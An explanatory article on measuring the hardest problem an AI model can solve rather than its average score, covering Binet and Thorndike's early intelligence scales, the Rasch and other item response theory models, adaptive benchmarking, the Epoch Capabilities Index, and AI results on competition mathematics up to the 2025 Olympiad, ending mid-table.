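# Measuring the hardest problem an AI model can solve instead of its average score

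## Two questions a test can answer: how many problems, and how hard

A benchmark is a set of problems, with a method for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models and track their progress. The usual result is the model's average accuracy, which is the percentage of problems it answers correctly, with every problem counting equally. A model that answers 60 out of 100 problems correctly scores 60%, whether it missed the 40 hardest problems or 40 easy ones.

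The same answers can also show how hard a problem the model can solve. This requires ranking the problems by difficulty and finding the hardest ones the model solved. The number of problems solved and the difficulty reached often agree, because a model that solves more problems than its rivals usually solves harder ones too. But a model may fail at easy problems and succeed at difficult ones, or solve a difficult problem once and then fail at it four times in a row. In such cases, its average accuracy is a poor guide to the hardest problem it can solve.

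The difference matters for safety because AI developers and governments rely partly on tests to learn when a model is nearing a danger threshold, a capability level at which they say it needs stronger safeguards. Which measure gives better warning? And how far can anyone trust results on the hardest problems, where successes are few and one lucky guess or marking error can change the outcome?

### The success curve

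Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail at it on the next. Its success probability on a problem is the chance that it solves that problem in one attempt. Nobody can observe this chance directly. Testers estimate it by letting the model try several times and counting the successes. Average accuracy on a test of N problems is then an estimate of the mean success probability:

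average accuracy ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the success probability on problem 1, and so on. The formula has no term for difficulty, so failing the easiest problem lowers the score as much as failing the hardest.

Unlike an average score, a success curve accounts for difficulty by plotting the model's probability of success against the difficulty of the problems. The curve typically starts high for easy problems, drops through a middle region and ends near zero. Researchers usually fit the results with a logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve between 100% and 0%. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives a common version from item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of success rises with the test taker's capability and falls with the problem's difficulty.

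Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues drew such curves for 15 language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote rubrics that grade a question from 0 to 5 or more on each of 18 kinds of demand, and had a language model apply them to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks. For knowledge of the natural sciences, they kept the roughly 3,800 questions on which no other demand had a higher grade. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct answered 62% of these correctly, and its fitted curve crossed 50% at level 4.3.

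Zhou and colleagues then considered what would happen if someone padded the test with many copies of its 699 level-5 questions. The model's average accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at level 5 and its crossing point of 4.3 would stay the same. Average accuracy therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as the model, and whoever chooses the mix can change it. The crossing point is unaffected by the mix only if the grades are sound and the questions at each level are much alike. Replacing the level-5 questions with others of the same grade that the model found easier would shift the curve.

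An average score also predicts single results poorly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model that scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition. We can't estimate its chance of solving a particular competition problem from that score alone, even if we know the problem is very easy or very hard.

### The difficulty threshold and the hardest problem solved

There are two common ways to describe how hard a problem a model can solve. The difficulty threshold is the difficulty at which the model's success probability falls to a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. When testers measure difficulty by the working time a human would need, this threshold is called the time horizon. The hardest problem solved is the most difficult problem that the model has solved at least once. Every answer on the test helps to estimate the threshold, but the hardest problem solved is a maximum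 and can depend on a single answer.

Two models can solve the same number of problems but differ in the hardest one they solve. Suppose two models each attempt a set of ten problems five times, with the problems numbered from 1 (easiest) to 10 (hardest). Model A solves problems 1 to 6 every time and never solves the others. Model B solves problems 1 to 5 every time, and on one of its five runs it also solves problem 9. On that run, both models solve six problems and score 60%.

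B's other four runs score 50% each. Across all five runs, B's success rate is 100% on problems 1 to 5, 20% on problem 9 and zero on the rest, so its average accuracy is (5 + 0.2) / 10, or 52%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the run where B solves problem 9 | 60% | 60% |
| Average accuracy over five runs | 60% | 52% |
| 50% difficulty threshold, from five runs | between 6 and 7 | between 5 and 6 |
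| Hardest problem solved | 6 | 9 |

A has the higher threshold, but B has solved the harder problem, and both rankings are valid. A logistic curve fitted to all fifty of B's attempts crosses 50% at a difficulty of about 5.7. It gives B a chance of less than 1% on each attempt at problem 9, which B solved once in five tries. That success may have been an accident, but B may also have a real, though unreliable, ability that problem 9 requires. A tester who looked only at the threshold would miss it.

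More attempts can raise the hardest problem solved but never lower it, so a claim about that result means little without the number of attempts. Suppose that B's true success probability on problem 9 is 20%. A tester who ran the set once would have an 80% chance of recording problem 5 as B's hardest and placing B below A. With five runs, the chance of at least one success on problem 9 is about 67%. More attempts do not systematically raise or lower average accuracy or the threshold, but they make both more precise. The threshold needs that precision, because a logistic curve fitted only to B's lucky run would cross 50% at about 6.6, as high as A's.

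A model's measured limit also depends on the success rate chosen. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, asked twelve models to continue sequences such as the first letters of the chemical symbols in order. He measured each sequence's difficulty in bits, combining the information in the most efficient hint that lets a small reference model continue the sequence with the logarithm of the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the small model processes on the way. The hardest of the 51 sequences measured 380 bits. The fitted success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell to two-thirds at 129 bits and to one-third at 190 bits, so its limit is a band about 60 bits wide in which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

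When two models' bands overlap, their order can also depend on the required success rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was three bits ahead of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash at a success rate of two-thirds, but three bits behind at one-third. A three-bit gap on 51 sequences is too small to rank the models, but the reversal shows that "the hardest problem a model can solve" has no definite meaning without a required success rate.

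On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, the share of problems solved at least once was much higher than the average score on a single run. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports a best single-run score of 29%. When Epoch AI pooled all the runs it had collected, from many models, 165 of the 290 problems (57%) had at least one correct solution. The corresponding measure for a single model is pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts.

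Epoch AI pointed out that the average could later rise in two ways. Models might become more reliable on the 57%, or they might begin to solve problems that no earlier model had solved. Only the second would mark a clear advance in capability, and the average alone does not distinguish between them.

Whether reliability or a first success matters more depends on the task. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts an autopilot, where anything short of near-perfect control may be equally useless, with scientific breakthroughs, where any rate of success could be transformative. An autopilot test needs a threshold set at a very high success rate. For breakthroughs, a 50% threshold could stay the same while the important change happened at much lower success rates.

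### Age levels, altitude and width

Psychologists met the same difficulty in the early twentieth century. In 1904 a French government commission decided that no child should enter a special class without an examination, but left open how to examine them. To address this, the psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon published a series of tests in order of difficulty in 1905. In 1908 they published a scale that assigned each test to the age at which children normally pass it. A child's result was a level, such as "nine years", rather than a share of right answers. *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (Binet and Simon, 1916) collects their papers in English.

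Binet and Simon never found the clean break they would have liked, where a child passes every test up to some point and fails every test after it. With such a break, counting the tests a child passed would also have given the child's exact limit. Instead, ten nine-year-olds passed 44 of 50 attempts at the tests for age nine and 36 of 50 at the tests for age ten. In present terms, their success curve sloped gently, from 88% at one level to 72% at the next. Individual children also differed in which tests they failed, and Binet and Simon thought it absurd to judge a child's intelligence by any single test.

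Binet and Simon needed a rule for turning test results into a level, and admitted that any rule would be partly arbitrary. Their 1908 version started from the highest age at which a child passed all the tests, with one failure allowed, and added a year for every five tests passed beyond that level. Binet's 1911 revision counted each further test as a fifth of a year. The level therefore depended partly on how many tests a child passed, as well as on how hard they were. Under the 1911 rule, a child who passed everything for age six and eight scattered tests for ages seven to ten had a level of 6 + 8/5, or 7.6, the same as a child who passed everything for age seven, three tests for age eight and nothing harder.

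The procedure required the examiner to test on both sides of the child's limit. Lewis Terman's *Condensed Guide for the Stanford Revision*, written for the American version of the scale, told examiners to include at least one year level in which the child failed nothing and at least one in which the child passed nothing. A benchmark meets that condition only if it contains problems that are too hard for the model. Without them, the model's success rate doesn't fall as the problems get harder, so there is no threshold to find.

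In 1927, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, with Bregman and other colleagues, distinguished the two quantities in *The Measurement of Intelligence*. They used "altitude" for how hard a task a person can do and "width" for how many tasks the person can do at a given level of difficulty, and treated speed separately. Their diagram of an intellect is a grid of 320 tasks in twenty rows of sixteen, with harder rows higher up and the tasks the person cannot do shaded. Altitude is how far up the unshaded squares reach, and width is how many of them are in a given row. Test makers had confused the two because they usually rise together, but Thorndike and colleagues wanted to measure each on its own.

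They considered altitude by far the more important, because nothing can replace it. If the best available person can do only 72 tasks of a certain difficulty and the work requires 144, an employer can hire other people to do the rest, but hiring more people won't help if nobody can do a task at the next level of difficulty. The argument is stronger for AI models, because an operator can increase width and speed at little cost by running many copies of one model.

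Even so, Thorndike and colleagues declined to measure a person by the hardest thing he had done. They thought it unsafe to assume that he could also do every easier task, because intellectual tasks are so varied and people specialise. Model B, for example, solved problem 9 but failed 6, 7 and 8. The assumption is safer in high jumping, where someone who clears a bar at six feet can surely clear one at five feet ten.

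In one illustration they instead used a threshold, the highest level at which a person gets a certain percentage of the tasks right. The experimenter chooses the percentage, such as 50%, 60% or 90%. They expected a person's result to vary between examinations. Their imaginary adult takes a hundred such examinations and reaches one level in 50 of them, a second level in 27 and a third in 23.

All of this requires a scale of difficulty. Width can be counted and speed can be timed, but difficulty has no ready-made unit, so Thorndike and colleagues had to derive one from the percentage of a known group that succeeds at each task. Of 3,190 ninth-grade pupils, 60% completed one test sentence correctly and 30.5% completed another. If ability within the grade follows a bell curve, the easier sentence is about 0.25 standard deviations below the average pupil's ability and the harder one about 0.51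 above it. These positions depend on which pupils took the test and on the assumed shape of the curve.

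## Estimating ability and difficulty together: item response theory

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of every problem and the ability of every test taker together, from one table of right and wrong answers. It assumes a shape for the success curve, but it doesn't need to assume how ability varies among the test takers, as Thorndike and colleagues did to place a task on their scale of difficulty. Psychologists developed the theory to separate ability from the difficulty of the test, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that AI evaluation needs a comparable theory of measurement.

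### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. Each test taker has one number, an ability θ, and each problem has one number, a difficulty b, on the same scale. The success probability depends only on the gap between them:

success probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem at its own level. The chance rises to 73% if the problem is one unit easier and 95% if it is three units easier. It falls to 27% if the problem is one unit harder and 5% if it is three units harder.

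To fit the formula, software adjusts all the abilities and difficulties until the recorded answers are as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the analyst has to choose where zero lies.

Ability in the Rasch model, θ, is a difficulty threshold: the difficulty at which the test taker has a 50% chance of success. The 80% threshold is 1.39 units lower. This distance is the same for every AI model because the Rasch model gives all test takers' success curves the same slope, so changing the required success rate cannot change their order. If the Rasch model were exactly right, the reversal that Hernández-Orallo found between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash could not happen.

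### Why the total score is enough

Suppose that a test has five problems, with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The maximum-likelihood estimate of a model's ability is the value of θ that makes its answers most probable. Under the Rasch model, that value satisfies

P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + P₅ = number of problems solved

where P₁ is the success probability on the first problem, and so on. In other words, it is the ability at which the expected number of solutions equals the actual number.

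| Problems solved | Average accuracy | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | no finite estimate |
| 1 | 20% | −1.93 |
| 2 | 40% | −0.59 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.93 |
| 5 | 100% | no finite estimate |

It makes no difference which problems the model solved. To see why, multiply the success probabilities of the problems it solved by the failure probabilities of those it missed. If it solved r problems whose difficulties add up to S, the result is

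e^(rθ) × e^(−S) / [(1 + e^(θ − b₁)) × … × (1 + e^(θ − b₅))]

S appears only in a factor that does not contain θ, so it changes the probability of the answers by the same proportion at every ability and cannot help distinguish one ability from another. All the information about ability in the answers is therefore contained in the total score, r, which statisticians call a sufficient statistic.

For example, one model might solve the problems at −2, −1 and 0 while another solves those at −2, −1 and 2. The first set of answers is 7.4 times as probable as the second, but this ratio is the same whatever the model's ability, so both models get an ability estimate of 0.59.

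Average accuracy and the Rasch threshold rank models identically when every model attempts the same problems. The only difference is that one more solved problem raises the threshold more when a model has solved almost none or almost all of them.

If two models have the same total and one solved a harder problem, it must also have missed an easier one, and under the Rasch model these two unexpected results cancel exactly. In the earlier example, models A and B both solved six problems on one run. If the ten problems are one unit apart in difficulty, the Rasch model gives both an ability of about 6.5, so B's success on problem 9 does not raise its estimate above A's.

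### When average accuracy and the threshold disagree

The two rankings can differ when models attempt different problems. Suppose one model solves three of the five problems above, while another solves two of five problems that are each two units harder. The first model has higher average accuracy (60% against 40%) but lower ability (0.59 against 1.41). To put both sets of problems on one scale, testers need a link between them, such as problems that appear in both sets or models that have attempted both.

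Even on a shared set, some problems may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each problem a discrimination, a:

success probability = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

With a discrimination of 1, the chance of success rises from 27% to 73% as ability goes from one unit below the problem's difficulty to one unit above. With a discrimination of 2, it rises from 12% to 88%. Ability is still the difficulty at which the chance of success is 50%, but each solved problem now counts toward the ability estimate in proportion to its discrimination.

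Suppose the middle problem of the five has a discrimination of 2 and the others have 1. A model that solves the middle problem and any two others has a weighted total of 4, and so does a model that solves only the other four. Their average accuracies are 60% and 80%, but both have an estimated ability of 0.68. The weights still don't depend on difficulty, so solving a hard problem adds more to the total than solving an easy one only if the hard problem has a higher discrimination.

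Guessing complicates matters further. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing will be right about a quarter of the time. The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor, c:

success probability = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

With a floor of 25%, a model whose ability equals the problem's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time, so ability is no longer the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. If the discrimination is 1 and the problem's difficulty is three units above the model's ability, the model still gets it right 29% of the time, and about five in six of those right answers are guesses. A right answer to a hard problem is therefore weak evidence of ability when the model has missed many easier ones. On a multiple-choice test, B would get less credit under the three-parameter model for problem 9 than for an easier problem of equal discrimination.

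All three formulas also assume that each model has a single ability that applies to every problem. If one model is better at mathematics and another at programming, their order depends on how many problems of each kind the test contains. Neither average accuracy nor a single threshold can then give a ranking that holds for both skills.

### Test information and perfect scores

A problem says most about a model's ability when the outcome is hard to predict. In the two-parameter model, the information from one problem is

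information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the model's success probability on it. Information peaks at a²/4, when the difficulty equals the model's ability, and falls towards zero on problems that the model is almost sure to solve or almost sure to miss. Adding up the information from all the problems gives the test information. The standard error of the ability estimate, its typical error from chance, is roughly one divided by the square root of that sum.

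In the Rasch model, where every discrimination is 1, 100 problems whose difficulty equals an AI model's ability give an estimate of that ability with a standard error of 0.2 units. If every problem were three units too easy, the AI model would solve 95% of them, and the tester would need about 550 to reach the same precision. A large benchmark can therefore give imprecise estimates for the strongest models if most of its problems are too easy for them.

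A perfect score has no finite ability estimate, because the success probabilities would have to add up to the number of problems, and each probability is always below 1. On the five-problem test, a model with an ability of 4 has an 82% chance of a perfect score, and a model with an ability of 6 has a 97% chance. Raising the ability further always makes a perfect score more probable.

Software can still report a number if the analyst supplies a prior, an assumption made before the test about which abilities are plausible. The number then depends heavily on that assumption. From the answers alone, the analyst can infer only a lower limit, namely that the model is probably well above the level of most of the test. The difficulty of a problem that no model has solved also has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate.

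### Choosing problems to suit the model

If a problem is most informative near the model's own level, a tester can save effort by choosing each problem based on the answers so far, as computerised exams for people do. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this method to language models. They first fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks, using the published answers of 102 language models. Every new model starts with the same problem. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused problem that is most informative at that level. A right answer usually leads to a harder problem and a wrong one to an easier problem.

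Hofmann and colleagues tried the method on six models still in training, using between 61 and 94 saved versions of each. In one test, they used scores on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another benchmark of the same capability. With ten randomly chosen problems and average accuracy, the predicted rank was off by 20 places on average. Scoring random problems with item response theory reduced the error to 14.1 places, and also choosing the problems adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 problems, the errors were much closer, at 9.1 places for average accuracy and 8.3 for the full method.

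The scores also fluctuated less from one saved version to the next. On a measure where lower means less fluctuation, the full method scored 4.9 with 500 problems, against 10.2 for average accuracy. Item response theory with randomly chosen problems scored 10.9, so the theory alone did not reduce fluctuation. Other researchers had already criticised the theory for making benchmark results noisier. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for two earlier methods and traced the noise to those methods' use of the same problems for every model.

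During the last 30% of one model's training, its estimated ability also kept improving while its average accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fluctuated around the same level. Unlike average accuracy, the ability estimate was not dominated by problems that most models of its strength had solved.

Adaptive selection also helps avoid questions with a wrong answer key. Strong models do no better on these questions than weak ones, so the questions tend to have low discrimination and the program rarely picks them. On the knowledge test MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. But a hard problem that a few otherwise unremarkable models can solve will also have low discrimination, and the program will tend to skip it. An adaptive test therefore finds a model's threshold efficiently but could miss isolated successes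 far above it, which a safety tester wants to see.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, and the research organisation Epoch AI maintains the index. Its formula is the two-parameter model with a benchmark in place of a single problem:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

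C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to discrimination. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability.

The slopes differ widely between benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. So ARC-AGI is better at separating models near that difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of capability.

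In June 2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Few models have been tested on all of them, but many have been tested on several, and their scores show how the benchmarks compare in difficulty. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder. A recent model tested only on the hard benchmarks can then be placed on the same scale as an old one tested only on the easy ones. This allows comparisons over several years, even though scores on individual benchmarks reach their maximum in that time.

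The index is therefore a kind of difficulty threshold, but it is calculated from average accuracies, so it doesn't show which problems a model solved within a benchmark.

Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index was launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, by Epoch AI's estimate.

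Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest record, 174, on its release on November 9, 2026. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Top scores have risen faster since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI measured a rise of 14 points a year among them, compared with 6 points a year among other models. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

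The same month, Epoch AI adopted a new statistical method, which Barry (2026) introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. It produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average, but researchers can now also estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

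Uncertainty varies widely along the scale. In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, before the change of method, the 90% interval for GPT-5.1 was 2.3 points wide. For Claude Fable 5, near the top, it was 6.4 points, and for a weak model from 2023 it was 39. GPT-5.1's interval is narrow partly because the model is close to GPT-5, whose score is fixed by definition. Test information also matters, because models at either extreme have fewer benchmarks near their level.

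Perfect scores are a problem here too, because the new method cannot handle a score of exactly 100%. Epoch AI changes it to 99.9% before fitting. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to about 22 points. A model's other scores also count, so its place on the index need not move nearly that far. The choice still has an effect, which Tim H (2026) pointed out within days of the change in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Epoch AI limits this effect by including only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

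A single capability number also hides differences between skills. Lee split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, soon after that model appeared. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, and its 170 in mathematics was a record, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field, which matters to anyone using the index to watch for a particular dangerous skill.

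### Difficult for models, difficult for people

All these methods define a difficult problem as one that the tested models tend to fail. Concluding that only strong models solve the hardest problems is therefore partly circular, because the hardest problems are by definition those that few models solved. The difficulty estimate also doesn't show why models fail a problem, which may require long reasoning or just a fact that is missing from most training data.

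Such a scale can be tested on models that were not used to make it. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the Rasch model to six datasets, each with answers from more than 4,000 language models. They sorted the questions in each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, then tested models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which they had left out of the fit. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest. The scale therefore also works for new models, at least for those built in much the same way as the models used in the fit.

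The difficulty estimates match human ideas of difficulty much less well. Kordi and colleagues calculated rank correlations between their estimates and features such as school grade, answer length and number of reasoning steps. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The highest value for any feature on any dataset was 0.56, for answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but −0.08 on MATH. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, questions with longer answers were if anything easier for the models, with a correlation of −0.28.

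These numbers don't prove that models and people find different problems hard, because answer length is a crude measure of difficulty. A better test would compare models' and people's success rates on the same questions. But for ARC, a set of school science questions, the comparison included experts' ratings of each question as easy, medium or hard, and even those had only a weak positive correlation with difficulty for the models. A capability score based on models' answers therefore can't be read as a level of human expertise without separate evidence from people.

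In an earlier study, published in *Nature* in 2024, Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues found closer agreement, with problems that people found easier generally being easier for the models too. They tested models from the GPT, Llama and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. For each task they chose a measure of difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum. The larger models, and those with more training to follow instructions, had improved on hard problems, but even they had no range of easy problems on which they could be trusted to make no mistakes.

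Such failures conflict with all three formulas, in which success becomes almost certain as problems get easier. Under the Rasch model, missing only the easiest of the five problems lowers the ability estimate to 1.93, the same as missing only the hardest. Psychometricians can add a fourth parameter that caps the probability of success below 100%, so that an occasional slip on an easy problem lowers a strong model's estimate less. The estimate then better indicates how hard a problem the model can solve, but is less useful for judging how reliably it does simple work.

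The models in the 2024 study are now old, and some gaps of this kind have closed quickly. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, Epoch AI's fitted curve implies a score of about 4% for a model at the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 72% for one at the level of GPT-5, released fourteen months later. But high capability scores don't guarantee competence at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

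At the other end of the scale, Hofmann and colleagues point out that problems none of the original models solved all receive the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model will quickly reach these problems, and the estimates don't show which of them are harder. Refitting with newer models helps only once some of those models have solved some of the problems. To rank unsolved problems by difficulty, testers need a measure that doesn't depend on models' answers.

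## Tests sorted by difficulty, and the ceiling of competition mathematics

Testers can measure a problem's difficulty by how often people solve it, or ask an expert how hard it is. They can then sort a benchmark into difficulty levels before any model attempts it, and report the success rate at each level as well as the average.

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical difficulty to every problem in six datasets. Three of the datasets come from mathematics competitions, programming contests and chess puzzles, which have records of many thousands of people's results. The mathematics competitions publish the percentage of students who solved each problem, and Ding and colleagues used item response theory to turn these percentages into difficulties. Programmers and chess players get better with practice, so for them the researchers used Glicko-2, a rating system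 that allows a player's strength to change over time. Each attempt is treated as a game between the person and the problem, and both have a rating.

These difficulties have margins of error. One programming exercise, finding the smallest multiple of k above n, has a difficulty of 0.06, and a much harder problem about networks has a difficulty of 0.58, each give or take 0.12. The data easily separate these two but could not rank two exercises of neighbouring difficulty. For the other three datasets, Ding and colleagues relied on the answers of thousands of language models, so those difficulties are again partly circular.

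### What a report by level adds

A test often needs only a few broad levels of difficulty. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) has three sets of algebra problems: 150 textbook exercises (FATE-M), 100 problems at the level of honours or graduate exams (FATE-H), and 100 at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams (FATE-X). The model has to write each proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

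DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the best of the eight systems tested, had 64 attempts at each problem. It solved 94 of the textbook exercises, three of the FATE-H problems and none of the FATE-X problems, an average of 28% over all 350. The results by level distinguish it from a system that solved 28% of the problems at every level, which would have the same average but could prove some doctoral-level theorems, as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could not.

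To check that the levels were in the right order, Jiang and colleagues gave some of the problems to PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in algebra. The participants spent an average of half an hour on each problem and solved 73% of the FATE-H problems and 21% of the FATE-X ones.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the models' scores, because the people wrote ordinary proofs and the models had to write Lean. Several models first worked out a proof in ordinary language, and experts found these drafts correct much more often than the Lean code that followed. Also, 38% of the FATE-X problems use concepts that were missing from Lean's main library. The models' score of zero on FATE-X therefore reflects the difficulty of Lean as well as that of the algebra.

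Since all eight systems scored zero on FATE-X, it could not rank them. Terman required his examiners to include a level at which the child passed nothing, and FATE-X did meet that condition. But a level can quickly stop meeting it. Jiang and colleagues tested systems from 2025, and models have since become far better at writing Lean. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced valid Lean proofs for 25 of 53 results from recent research papers.

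### Two scales for competition problems

Competition mathematics has problems at every level, from school exercises to ones that almost no contestant solves, and people have been rating their difficulty for years. In the United States, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 problems with numerical answers. Students who do well enough can go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six problems that require written proofs, as does the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

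The Art of Problem Solving, a company that prepares students for these competitions, rates problems from all of them on a single 10-point scale. Level 1 is an ordinary school word problem, and level 10 is generally too hard even for the hardest competitions. The ratings depend on a problem's position in the contest, so the opening problems of the AIME have the same rating every year, however hard they turn out to be.

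Evan Chen, who coaches the US team at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), rates individual problems from 0 to 60 in steps of five in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025). A problem rated 5 is the easiest that could appear at the IMO. At 25, members of the top teams may begin to have trouble, and at 40 no country should get full marks. Chen calls problems rated 50 "brutal" and expects fewer than about five contestants to solve them. Problems rated 55 and 60 are unsuitable for a timed exam.

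Chen uses contestants' scores as evidence of difficulty but does not convert them directly into ratings. At the 2017 IMO, contestants averaged 2.3 points out of 7 on problem 2 and only 0.04 on problem 3, yet Chen rates both at 40. Markers gave generous partial credit on problem 2, and that problem took contestants so long that few had time for problem 3. When Chen gave students problem 3 on its own, they often solved it. A success rate can therefore be a misleading measure of difficulty even when the test-takers are very able.

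Expert ratings also have weaknesses. Chen ends the explanation of the scale with a warning: "These ratings are a whole lot of nonsense. Don't take them seriously." Chen assumes the knowledge of a well-trained student and rates a problem higher when its solution involves long, error-prone calculation. The same problem may be much easier for a language model, which has read far more mathematics than any student and for which pages of algebra are less of an obstacle.

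### Success by level in 2025

In 2025, Epoch AI combined the two scales and looked up how well AI models did at each level. It used the Art of Problem Solving's levels for the AIME and split the olympiad problems into three further levels by their MOHS rating. It used only competitions from that year to limit the risk that models had seen the problems in training.

| Level | Problems | Best results in 2025 |
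|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | AIME, problems 1 to 13 | Several models scored above 95% at each level |
| 6 | AIME, problems 14 and 15 | GPT-5 scored 69% and solved every problem at least once in four attempts |
| 7 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 5 to 15 | GPT-5 scored above 67% |
| 8 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 20 to 35 | At least one system solved each problem |
| 9 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 40 to 50 | No system solved either problem |

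The table gives a rough difficulty threshold for GPT-5. The model's success rate fell below 80% between levels 5 and 6 but was still above 50% at level 7. An average over all the problems would have depended mostly on the AIME, whose two exams supply 30 of them each year.

The AIME's large share also leaves the least data at the levels that matter most, with four problems at level 6, four at level 8 and two at level 9. Epoch AI therefore looked for more evidence at both ends of this range. On 15 problems of about level 6 from another competition, GPT-5 scored 78%. For the top levels, Epoch AI took two problems from the 2024 IMO, one at level 8 and one at level 9, and gave the public version of Google's Deep Think ten attempts at each, all of which failed. Ten failures on a problem are limited evidence, because a model with a 26% chance of solving it on each attempt would still fail all ten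 about 5% of the time.

Level 9 was also too broad to describe the limit of AI in general. AlphaProof, a specialised Google system that writes proofs in Lean, had solved a level 9 problem from the 2024 IMO rated MOHS 40, but no AI system had come close to solving a "brutal" level 9 problem rated MOHS 50.

### The 2025 Olympiad

IMO contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Expert markers give each proof up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. About 8% of contestants win gold medals. Each day usually has one easy, one medium and one hard problem, but in 2025 the MOHS ratings of the six problems were 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50.

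Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and failed on the sixth. Each model scored 35 points, just enough for gold. The IMO certified Google's result, while OpenAI evaluated its own model, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

These were the first gold-medal scores by AI, but Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that they gave little information about how far the frontier had moved. The hardest problem the two models solved was rated 25. Google had reported two months earlier that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available to the public before the 2025 IMO, solved the problem rated 25 in one of four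 attempts, choosing each time from 32 of its own drafts. The sixth problem, rated 50, was much harder than any problem an AI system had solved.

No problem on the 2025 paper had a MOHS rating between 25 and 50, so that paper would give the same score to all systems that solve every problem up to a limit in that range and none above it. The 2024 paper, whose problems were rated 5, 25, 45, 10, 35 and 40, could separate four such systems.

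| Hardest rating the system can solve | Score on the 2024 paper | Score on the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21 | 35 |
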